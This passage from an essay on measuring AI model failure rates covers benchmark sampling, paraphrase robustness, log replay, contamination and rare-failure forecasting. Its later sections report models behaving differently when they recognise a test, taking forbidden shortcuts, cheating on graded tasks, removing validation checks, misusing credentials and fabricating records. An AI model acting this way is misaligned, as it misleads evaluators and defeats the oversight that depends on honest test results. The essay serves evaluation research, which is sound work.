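Suppose five models have answered 1,000 questions in groups of 500, 300 and 200, and each model passes either all or none of the questions in each group. Three questions, one from each group, weighted at 50%, 30% and 20%, then reproduce every model's full score exactly. But a sixth model may pass only some of the questions in a group. If it passes the chosen question from the largest group but only 60% of that group overall, the three-question test overstates that group's contribution to its score by 20 points.

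Chasalow and Levy retell a textbook example that works the same way. To estimate the average length of people's right arms, we could measure the people whose left arms are closest to the known average. This works because the two lengths are closely related, but we couldn't use the same people to estimate average income. A small benchmark likewise depends on new models resembling the old ones. A random subset of 100 questions has a larger error for familiar models, but its standard error is at most 5 points for any model whose developer didn't know which questions would be in the subset.

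A small subset of a benchmark can at best represent that benchmark. If the benchmark contains one request of each of the 1,000 types, a good subset will reproduce the assistant's 40% score on the benchmark, not its 93.3% pass rate on traffic.

When the benchmark does represent use, its error adds to the small version's error in reproducing it. Mustafa and Varadarajan state this rule for ε-approximations. If a set represents the whole to within ε and a subset represents that set to within ε′, the subset represents the whole to within ε + ε′. So if a benchmark is accurate to within 4 points and a small version reproduces it to within 2, the small version is accurate to within 6, for properties in the class that both were built for. If it is unknown how accurately the benchmark represents use, the small version's accuracy is also unknown, even if the two scores always agree.

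## How real test sets are drawn

A tester who wants an evaluation set to represent a target distribution has to meet four conditions:

1. She states which inputs the claim is about.
2. She has a list of those inputs or a process that produces them, which survey statisticians call a *sampling frame*.
3. She knows each input's chance of selection.
4. Every input has some chance of selection, apart from inputs with negligible total weight.

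A pollster with a register of voters can come close to meeting all four conditions. There is no such register for next month's prompts, because users haven't written them yet. The closest substitute is a company's log of past conversations, but people who build test sets for language models usually write the questions themselves or take them from exams, older tests or AI-generated text.

### How researchers choose questions

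*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 papers that introduce benchmarks for language models. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, held between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and the language model GPT-4o mini narrowed them further to 522. Then 29 experts read those, kept 445 and recorded how each benchmark's creators had chosen the questions. Many creators had combined several methods.

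| Method | How the creators choose questions | Used at least in part | Used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | They define a range of tasks and pick questions strategically | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion | They keep every question that meets stated rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience | They take what is readily available | 27.0% or 39.3% | 12.3% |
| Random | They define a range of tasks and draw from it at random | 17.1% | 7.0% |

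It is unclear how many benchmarks used convenience sampling. In their results, Bean and colleagues write that 12.3% used only convenience sampling and "another 27.0%" used it as part of their strategy, which makes 39.3%. In their recommendations, they give the total as 27.0%.

None of these percentages is very reliable. Two reviewers independently coded 46 randomly chosen papers, and their answers about the sampling method overlapped by only 37.8% on average, which is little better than chance by the review's own measure. Still, random sampling could be the usual method only if the coding were badly wrong.

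Random sampling also doesn't guarantee that a benchmark represents real use. One of the review's examples, a benchmark for rewriting informal text as academic prose, uses texts sampled from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers. The sample may represent that collection well, but the drafts students paste into a chatbot could be quite different.

Convenience sampling can leave out a whole kind of input without anyone noticing. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers.

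Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only tasks invented for the test. According to the review's detailed breakdown, only 23 papers compared their results with a more realistic setting. The review's overall figure for such comparisons, 31.2%, also counts 119 papers whose benchmark was itself realistic. For most benchmarks, then, the papers give no direct evidence of how closely scores match results in real use.

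Bean and colleagues recommend random or stratified sampling and argue that a small, well-designed set can be more valid than a large one. They also advise checking the quality of every question and including variations that language models are known to handle poorly. They base this advice on conference papers and not on the tests that AI companies publish without peer review.

### What a benchmark's name promises

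A benchmark's name suggests a target population, but the questions may cover only part of that population. A "poetry" benchmark, for example, may contain no haikus. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for finding such gaps. The user describes a task, a language model turns the description into sample questions, and the tool searches about 70,000 questions from more than 20 benchmark collections for similar ones. A language model then removes results that are clearly off topic.

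To measure gaps, Diddee and colleagues took 20 broad skills and searched for six variants of each. They used a language model to judge what share of the results was relevant. The share was 87% for writing a function in Python, but 29% for Java and 10% for Go. In creative writing, it ranged from 76% for fantasy stories to 52% for historical fiction.

These are shares of search results, so they don't show how many questions about Go the benchmarks contain. The automatic judge also sometimes rated relevance too high. For topics that have their own specialized benchmark, it gave the search results an average relevance of 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, while human reviewers gave them 0.58. But an ordinary keyword search found the same pattern of gaps, so the pattern probably comes from the benchmarks rather than the tool's search method.

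The tool did better on subjects taken from existing benchmarks than on tasks modeled on real use. For the benchmark subjects, 89% of results were at least partly relevant, compared with 56% for practical requests that a language model had written from Clio, a collection of real-world uses of AI. One request was for tips on winter gardening. Diddee and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may contain few questions this specific, although specific requests may also be harder to search for.

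A company whose programmers work in Go learns little from a "programming" score that comes almost entirely from Python questions. Reweighting the results can't help much if the benchmark has hardly any Go questions.

### One question in many wordings

Even a benchmark that covers the right topics usually contains only one wording of each question, while users ask the same thing in many ways. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions. They tested 34 models on questions from six benchmarks. On average, the models gave the same answer to the original and all five paraphrases for 70% to 85% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

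Most models also scored lower when paraphrases replaced some of the original questions. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, 28 of the 34 models did worse and one did better. Lunardi and colleagues suspect that some models had seen the original questions during training.

*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) reports a more alarming figure, an average gap of 74.7 percentage points between the share of problems a model got right in at least one wording and the share it got right in every wording. The study tested eight publicly downloadable models of 7 to 34 billion parameters on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, with about 20 rewordings per problem generated by a language model. Microsoft's Phi-4, for example, scored 93.4% on the original wording of a set of school mathematics problems. It solved 38.2% in every wording and 99.2% in at least one.

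This gap is between two extremes, and it grows with the number of rewordings. A model that answers each wording correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, would get all 21 wordings right on only 34% of problems, so Phi-4's 38.2% is compatible with an average score well above 90%.

Some of the changes may not be due to the wording. Thakur and colleagues collected one answer per wording at temperature zero and treated these answers as free of random variation. But when Larsen repeated identical prompts at temperature zero, 5% to 12% of them received more than one label.

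Some rewordings may also have changed the problem. Language models wrote the rewordings, checked them and graded the answers, and no human reviewed their work. In one example, a problem gives the thickness of four books and asks for the total. The part of the reworded version printed in the paper has only questions and no measurements. Phi-4 replied that it didn't have enough information, which may have been correct. This rewording split the problem into smaller questions. Models lost 48.9% of their correct answers under this kind of rewording, the most of any kind, compared with 11.7% under changes in spacing.

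The figure that matters depends on what "most" means. Under a measure based on use, each wording counts in proportion to how often users choose it. A tester can estimate the average by drawing one wording of each question at random, in proportion to use, so she doesn't need to test 20. Under a filter, the core might contain every reasonable way of reporting a stolen card. The model then has to get all of them right, and testing one or two rewordings is a poor check. Thakur and colleagues found that testing one rewording revealed only 30% of the problems on which some rewording changed the result, while testing ten revealed 93%.

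All the questions in a test also share the wording of its general instructions. Motger, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features*, produced 9,000 versions of a prompt that asks a model to sort software requirements into two classes. Only the definitions of the classes differed. Features of the text, such as sentence length, predicted 38% to 42% of the variation in five models' scores. The effect of wording is therefore partly systematic, and a tester who uses one set of instructions throughout can't average it out by adding more questions.

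Formatting choices alone can also shift accuracy, by up to 76 percentage points according to an earlier finding cited in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025). Like the gap in Thakur's study, this is an extreme rather than a typical effect.

### Logs of real use

A company that runs a chatbot has a much better sampling frame than an outside researcher, because it can draw from requests that people actually sent. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* describes a way to test a new model on these requests before its release. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last response and has the new model write another. OpenAI then searches the new responses for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior and counts how often each known kind occurs.

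This count is a forecast, and OpenAI can check it by repeating the measurement on real traffic after the release and comparing the two rates, as *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* explains. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, OpenAI tried this on four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, and the method worked. A good forecast for these models is evidence that the log represents later traffic closely enough for the kinds of failure OpenAI counted. It is weaker evidence about kinds of failure the graders weren't looking for.

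The method meets the four conditions only for a limited population. The conversations come from people who already used OpenAI's products, so they can't include uses that begin only after the release. The conversations' earlier turns also contain the old model's answers. If the new model answers the first message differently, users may send a different second message, and no old conversation shows what it would be.

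A reader also needs to know which conversations the company left out. If it excludes 15% of its traffic for privacy reasons, even a very large sample can only narrow the overall failure rate to a range 15 percentage points wide.

With samples this large, grading errors can matter more than sampling error. If a grader wrongly flags one good response in 10,000, it will flag about 130 in 1.3 million even if the model never misbehaves. The company can reduce these false flags by having people check the flagged responses, but they also need to check some unflagged responses to find failures the grader missed.

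Outside researchers rarely have access to such logs, and OpenAI acknowledges that companies usually can't share private conversations. It has tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, as a substitute. People who let others publish their conversations may ask fewer questions about their health or their employer than other users do, and a public collection becomes outdated as people find new uses for AI. Outside researchers can calculate the sampling error for WildChat, but only a company with its own logs can measure how far results on WildChat differ from results on its traffic.

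Companies can also use logs to find failures without measuring how common they are. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses AI models to look for misbehavior by studying how users react. A confirmed case shows that the failure occurs, no matter how it was found. But users don't react to mistakes they haven't noticed, so the share of conversations this method flags isn't an estimate of the failure rate.

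### Hard cases from the log

Some test sets come from real conversations but deliberately overrepresent difficult ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card describes the "Production Benchmarks" as a more challenging set with conversations "representative of production data". A reader could easily take this to mean that the set resembles ordinary traffic. The GPT-5.5 card instead calls the conversations "representative of challenging examples from production data".

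The new wording is clearer, but it still doesn't let a reader work out a failure rate in use. Suppose an old model failed on 2% of traffic, and a tester draws her set at random from those failures. The new model fails on 30% of the set. The conversations the old model failed on therefore add 0.6 percentage points to the new model's overall failure rate.

The other 98% of traffic isn't in the set, so the test can't reveal failures on requests that the old model handled. If the new model fails on just 1% of those, its overall failure rate is about 1.6%, and most of its failures are on requests that were left out of the test. A random sample of ordinary traffic would include such requests.

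### Synthetic test sets

A tester who generates prompts with a program or a language model can meet all four conditions exactly, as long as the claim is about the generator's own output. She can draw as many independent prompts as she likes, so the binomial bounds apply. The certificates of Wadhwa and colleagues and of Chaudhary and colleagues are of this kind. A claim about users' requests requires a further step, because the generator may produce those requests in very different proportions or not at all.

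Generated questions are common in published benchmarks, though it's hard to tell how common. Bean and colleagues report that 31.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed included questions generated by language models. They also report that 47.5% used synthetic examples to increase their size. They don't explain the difference, but the higher figure may also include questions produced from templates. They warn that generated examples can make a benchmark less representative.

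Suppose one kind of request makes up 4% of traffic but only 0.1% of the generated prompts, so it is 40 times as common in use as in the test. By the earlier rule for carrying a result to another distribution, the tester can claim that at least 95% of real requests pass only if the failure rate on the generated prompts is at most 0.125%. Showing this takes about 2,400 prompts with no failures instead of 59, and the claim holds only if no other kind of request is underrepresented by more than a factor of 40. The tester can estimate these factors by sorting a sample of real requests and a sample of generated prompts into the same categories.

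The model that filters the prompts affects the distribution as much as the one that writes them, because prompts it rejects cannot be selected. Thakur and colleagues tested this by changing the models used for each job. In their main setup, rewording turned a correct answer into a wrong one on an average of 45.9% of problems. The figure fell to 36.2% when they replaced both the model that checked the rewordings and the one that graded the answers. Also replacing the model that wrote the rewordings lowered it only to 34.5%. A tester who publishes a synthetic set should therefore describe the filter and the grader as well as the generator.

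A more direct check is to compare scores on generated and real requests. The comparison should cover several models, because a generated set may be slightly too easy for one model and much too hard for another, especially if one of them wrote the prompts.

### Tasks with an environment

When an AI agent works on a task, its input includes the files, websites and tools in its environment. A request to free up disk space is harmless in a folder of temporary files and risky in a folder that holds the only copy of a company's accounts. The target distribution therefore has to cover requests and environments together. A tester who collects real requests but runs them all in an artificial environment has sampled only the requests.

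In WebShop, one of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues discuss, the shopping tasks come from real people, but the agent carries them out on a mock website. The results can show whether an agent understands what shoppers want, but not how it handles pop-up windows or a failed payment, unless the mock website includes them.

Environments also take a lot of work to build, so many tasks often share a few of them. Like versions of one question, tasks in the same environment may pass or fail together. Qiu's results suggest this for programming tasks from the same software project. If all the tasks in an environment always passed or failed together, 300 passes spread over 10 randomly drawn environments would support a pass rate of at least 74%, rather than the 99% that 300 independent tasks would support.

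Replaying logs is also harder for agents. A company can ask a new chatbot model for the next response using only the text of a conversation, but to replay an agent's work it also needs the files and websites as they were at the time. If the new agent opens a file that the old one never touched, the log doesn't contain the result. The company can restore a saved copy of the environment, but it can't do that for a live website or for a colleague who replied to the agent's email.

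### When an unrepresentative set is the right choice

Many evaluators choose unusual inputs on purpose, often for good reasons. One is to tell similar models apart, which is why OpenAI built its harder tests. Suppose two models fail on 1% and 0.5% of traffic. In a random sample of 1,000 requests, they would have about 10 and 5 failures, too small a difference to rule out luck. On 1,000 hard requests, where they fail 40% and 20% of the time, the difference would be obvious.

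But the way the tester picks hard cases can determine which model scores higher. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of requests, and their failures are independent. If the tester builds the set from requests that the first model failed, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 90%, although they are equally good. A set built from an older model's failures gives its successor the same unfair advantage. For a fair comparison, the tester should choose hard cases without looking at either model's results, or include equal numbers of failures from both.

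A comparison of models on unusual inputs is useful to a customer only if the model that does better on them also does better on the customer's own inputs. Lunardi and colleagues provide some evidence that rankings carry over in this way. Paraphrasing lowered most scores but barely changed the ranking of their 34 models, with a rank correlation above 0.9 on every benchmark. However, the models' average scores ranged from 24% to 87%, and a ranking is easier to preserve when scores are so spread out. Two models one point apart could still swap places.

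Changing the questions themselves can have a larger effect. When Diddee and colleagues ranked eight models on different sets of relevant questions about the same topic, some rankings agreed and others were nearly reversed. For example, models that led on a multiple-choice test of Hindu knowledge came close to last on text-completion questions about Hinduism from another benchmark. A customer choosing between two similar models should therefore test both on a sample of her own requests.

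Rare but serious failures are another reason to choose inputs deliberately. If one request in 100,000 is for help with a weapon, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. Even a model that helped with every such request would add only 0.001 percentage points to its overall failure rate. An evaluator concerned about weapons should collect dangerous requests and report how often the model helps with them. If she chose them by hand, that rate applies only to her collection, but each harmful answer is still a real failure of the model.

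Must-pass checks don't require a population estimate. If a bank requires its assistant to handle every listed way of reporting a stolen card, it has to justify its choice of list, but it doesn't need to know how often customers use each wording.

| Kind of test set | Claim it can support | What a claim about future use also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of a recent log | At most a certain share of that traffic fails | A limit on how much the traffic will change, and on what the log leaves out |
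| Benchmark of convenient or hand-picked questions | The model answers a certain share of these questions correctly | Evidence that scores on these questions match results in use |
| Hard cases from a log | The new model fixes a certain share of known failures | A random sample to look for new failures |
| Synthetic prompts | At most a certain share of the generator's prompts fail | A limit on how much more common any kind of prompt is in use |
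| Agent tasks in a few environments | The agent succeeds on a certain share of tasks in those environments | A random sample of the environments where people will use it |
| Must-pass list | The model handles everything on the list | A reason to treat the list as the core of "most inputs" |

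## When inputs or behaviour respond to the test

A random sample of real requests supports a claim about future use only if the model fails on the same inputs inside and outside the test, and the distribution of future requests does not depend on how the model responds. Language models can violate both conditions, however carefully the tester draws the sample.

### When the model has seen the test

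The sampling bounds assume that whether an input passes does not depend on whether the tester drew it. Training a model on the test questions, which researchers call *contamination*, breaks this assumption.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment that deliberately contaminated a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After training on 15,000 ordinary examples, the model averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. After training on 10,000 ordinary examples and three copies of all six benchmarks, it averaged 53.3%. The score on one mathematics competition rose from 21.7% to 40%, while the score on another stayed at 77.5%. Training on 1.2 million ordinary examples gave an average of 61.2%, so a high score alone doesn't show that a model was contaminated.

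*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) cites recent audits in which an AI agent stated a task's hidden test requirements in 23% of its attempts, without having been given them. Its predecessor never did this. The agent kept following the requirements even after the task was changed to contradict them. The paper also tests four public *base models* (models not yet trained to be assistants) by giving them a few questions from each of 20 benchmarks to continue. Some of them wrote out other questions from the same benchmark, with options and answers.

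The paper proposes recalculating scores with every leaked question marked wrong. Suppose a model gets 450 of 500 questions right, and 100 of those had leaked. Its adjusted score is 350 out of 500, or 70%. This is probably too low, since the model might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. Leaving out all the leaked questions gives 350 out of 400, or 87.5%, which is a fair estimate only if the leaked questions were as hard as the rest.

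Removing the leak and testing again is better where possible. BrowseComp asks agents to find obscure facts on the web, where they may also come across the test's answers. In a multi-agent test of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found 11 problems solved this way. It blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the system still solved eight, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

Testers can't count on finding every leak. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no detection method consistently reliable. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases and fragments of solutions can remain in the training data even after exact copies of the questions are deleted. It is safer to use questions that can't have been in the model's training data. *FictionalQA* (2025) mentions two options, benchmarks that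 constantly replace their questions and private benchmarks that developers can reach only through a server.

If the conclusion of *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) holds generally, contamination matters less for comparing models than for estimating how often a model fails, which requires an accurate score.

A developer can also overfit to a test whose questions never enter the training data. Bean and colleagues point out that when many people try to improve on one benchmark, they end up selecting methods that suit it. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each of which passes 90% of traffic, and tests them all on the same 200 random requests. If their failures are independent, the best version will score about 94% by luck.

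If the developer uses each result to decide what to try next, she can't list the versions in advance. She can still limit the effect on her estimates by learning very little from each test. Suppose she runs 20 rounds and learns only whether each version reached a set score. Her decisions could then lead to at most about a million different versions, and by the earlier formula for a fixed list, about 9,750 draws are enough to estimate all of them to within 3 points. For 20 versions chosen in advance, about 3,700 draws would be enough. She could also draw a fresh sample to test only the final version, which takes 2,050 draws.

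### When the model recognizes the test

A model may behave well in an artificial environment and badly in a real one, even when the request is the same, if it can tell the two apart. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*.

The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports on a 2025 study that showed nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which were tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks, compared with 0.996 for human reviewers on the agent tasks. The models labelled too many transcripts as tests.

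Traditional tests are now easy for models to spot. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts of its own work came from tests. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

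With these figures, the earlier bound on weight ratios barely limits the possible failure rate in use. Conversations that don't look like tests make up 94.6% of real use but at most 1.1% of the tests, so they are at least 86 times as common in use. Even a 1% failure rate on the tests would allow a failure rate of 86% or more in use, unless the tester can show that recognizing a test makes little difference to behavior.

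It is harder to measure how often a model recognizes a test when nobody asks it whether it is being tested. Evaluators usually look for statements in the model's written reasoning that it is in a test. GPT-5.2 wrote that it was in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of its alignment tests, depending on the group of tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), the rate of such statements stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models.

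A low rate of such statements isn't strong evidence that the model hasn't noticed it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate test prompts from deployment prompts. The probes scored above 0.7 in all six models studied, where 0.5 is chance.

The newest system cards report more test awareness than earlier ones. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's tools linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. The blogger cheema (2026), who discusses these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the system card gives little information about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. OpenAI also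 found more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### Whether recognition changes behavior

*SayDo* (2026) tests language models as robot controllers on hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. It may have behaved better because it suspected a test, but it may also have suspected tests mainly on tasks where the danger was obvious. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change whether the model suspects a test while keeping the task the same.

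In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) added one sentence to a prompt to say that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment for this comparison, and peralice calls it very tentative. A model may also react differently to being told about a test than to clues it picks up by itself.

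Anthropic suppressed the internal representations associated with recognizing a test in Claude Opus 4.6. According to the passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model then cooperated somewhat more with misuse and harmful instructions, while other results changed little. Anthropic's ordinary tests may therefore underestimate misuse. But Anthropic also suggests that checking whether an input is a test may be one way the model detects misuse, in which case the check would help in real use too.

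The size and even the direction of the effect vary across other experiments. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes several. Schoen and colleagues added or removed thoughts about evaluation in models' reasoning, which changed how often the models acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues made similar changes to the reasoning of openly available models and found small effects at most. Abdelnabi and Salem found that the direction of the effect depended on the model.

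Recognising a test can even make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of how well six models respect warnings. They compared a safety test with roughly similar situations from the logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their reasoning, the models mentioned being in a test in 57% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

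The likely explanation is that models often misjudged what the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that they should respect warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that they should resist malicious instructions planted in their input, presumably because they took the warning for such an instruction. The test cases matched real ones only approximately. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test was more useful for ranking models than for estimating how often they fail.

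Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes another case where a test cue made behavior worse. Anthropic trained a version of Claude on badly designed, automatically graded tasks, and the model learned to cheat on them. It still refused to help with a terrorist plot, but Anthropic could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and putting a visible grader in its environment.

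Therefore, no standard correction can turn a test score into a failure rate in use. A tester can measure a cue's effect on a particular model by running the same tasks with and without the cue. If the results are the same, she still has to check that the model recognized the test in one version but not the other.

### Making tests resemble use

A more direct fix is to remove the cues that reveal the test. OpenAI's deployment simulation does this by having a new model continue real conversations. This brought three measures of test awareness to within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real traffic.

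Agents are harder to fool, because testers have to supply convincing results when the agents use tools. OpenAI had a language model invent these results for about 120,000 programming sessions from its own staff. A second model then had to pick the real continuation of a session over a simulated one. At first it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After OpenAI gave the simulator the original session, a saved copy of the code, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the second model couldn't tell them apart. OpenAI warns that newer models may detect flaws that older ones missed, so developers have to keep improving the simulation.

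*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) proposes two techniques for testers who write their own scenarios. In the first, the simulator drafts several possible next steps, revises them with advice from a copy of the tested model, and continues with the most realistic one. The second places the tested model inside software that resembles a real coding agent. Using both improved realism more than either alone.

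Testers can then check whether the model mentions tests more often in test scenarios than in real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison and finds similar rates, except in tests of *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. If the model still seems to recognize the tests, the tester may have to withhold a verdict. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

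### When people choose inputs to cause failure

Random sampling requires a target distribution that doesn't depend on the model. An attacker reads each answer before choosing the next message, so her inputs depend on what the model does. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one in 10,000 possible wordings of a dangerous request. Someone who tries 10,000 wordings at random has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, and someone who learns from each refusal may need far fewer attempts.

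A developer can respond by limiting the claim to typical use. A random sample can support the claim that "at most 1% of last month's requests got a harmful answer", but this gives almost no information about what a determined attacker could achieve. The developer can instead claim that the model refuses every request in a designated set, which is a "most" claim of the filter kind, with the set as its core. Testing every member can prove this claim, but an attacker can still use a request outside the set.

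The developer can also designate attack procedures instead of requests. A procedure is a fixed set of rules for choosing each message based on the previous answers. Once the procedure and the model are fixed, whole conversations have a probability distribution, even though nobody knows the individual messages in advance, so the tester can treat each conversation as one input.

Suppose she has ten procedures and wants to claim that, for each one, at most 1% of conversations end in a harmful answer. By the zero-failure rule, she can make this claim at 95% confidence if she runs 299 conversations under each procedure and none fails. She doesn't need a smaller error probability for each procedure. If the claim is false, at least one procedure has a failure rate above 1%, and that one alone has less than a 5% chance of passing. The claim combines both meanings of "most", because it covers every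 procedure in a designated set but allows a small weight of failures within each. It doesn't cover a procedure invented after the test.

OpenAI also lets AI agents search for failures without fixed rules. The agents change tasks and environments, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. They have found models that used other people's credentials, removed validation checks that blocked their progress and fabricated records to replace lost ones. Each finding proves that a failure is possible, but РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* notes that the results depend on the agents' access and resources and don't show how often a failure occurs in real use. If the search finds nothing, the developer can claim only that agents with that access and those resources found nothing.

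### When ordinary use changes

Ordinary users adapt too, since a different answer leads to a different next question. OpenAI measured how much this matters for a routine update. It had forecast GPT-5.4's behavior from users' conversations with GPT-5.2. After the release, it had GPT-5.4 continue both those conversations and new ones that users had held with GPT-5.4. Across the 20 kinds of misbehavior it tracked, the change of conversations alone would have made the forecasts wrong by a factor of about 2.5 at most. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test set-up and the real product. Simulating several turns of conversation didn't noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments.

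This is good evidence about one update to a chatbot. OpenAI warns against applying it to a model with substantially new abilities, which people may use for new purposes.

The forecasts had mixed success. Across several GPT-5 releases, when the rate of some misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", where the model uses a web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched for something. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later measured 35.2.

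Rates also changed while a model was in service, often by more than they differed from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also updating the models' standing instructions during that time. OpenAI now thinks it should have relied on the most recent traffic. Its forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 when based on conversations from the public WildChat collection, which date from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 when based on recent traffic. Some of that gap may come from differences between the users rather than the age of the data.

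### Failures too rare for the sample

Even a sample that represents the traffic perfectly can support too weak a claim. A failure rate of one in 100,000 requests means 10,000 failures in a billion. To show that the rate is no higher than one in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 consecutive passes.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict rare failures from much smaller samples. A prompt that gets a safe answer in the test may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. They call this chance the prompt's *elicitation probability*. Measuring it shows how close the prompt is to failing, which a pass-or-fail result does not.

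The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each prompt in the sample, either from many repeated answers or from the model's own probabilities for a particular answer.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of n, where one prompt in n scores at least that high.
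4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

A straight line here means that each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. The exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, so the factor is two thirds. Extending the line gives a probability of about 10^−2.67, or one in 460, for the worst of 10,000 prompts, and about one in 60 for the worst of 100,000. These predictions are possible even if the sample contains no harmful answers.

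The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution.

The tests used requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, and the forecasts used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the probability for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

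The forecasts had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If this average and the 72% figure cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The true probabilities were often tiny, so even errors this large often made little difference in absolute terms. These forecasts concerned the probability of one exact sentence. A smaller, more realistic experiment counted any answer containing a key piece of information. In that experiment, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt's probability would exceed one half.

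Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when a model answers each of many prompts once. As with repeated attempts at a single prompt, this chance can be high even if each answer is unlikely to be harmful.

The method assumes that the sample and the later prompts come from the same distribution, that nobody adapts to the model, and that the pattern among the ten highest scores continues far beyond the sample. Jones and colleagues checked the last assumption for at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold increase. The method also can't predict a failure that gives no warning in the sample. If a model always fails on one unusual kind of request, which makes up a millionth of traffic, and never comes close to failing on anything else, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain no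 sign of this failure.

OpenAI suggests sampling risky requests more heavily and weighting the results to correct for this. Suppose one request in 100,000 fails overall, and a filter selects 0.1% of traffic that includes 90% of the failures. Then 0.9% of the selected requests fail, so a sample of 1,000 of them will include about nine failures. The remaining requests still fail about once per million, so the tester needs about 3 million of them without a failure to rule out a higher rate.

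### Testing after release

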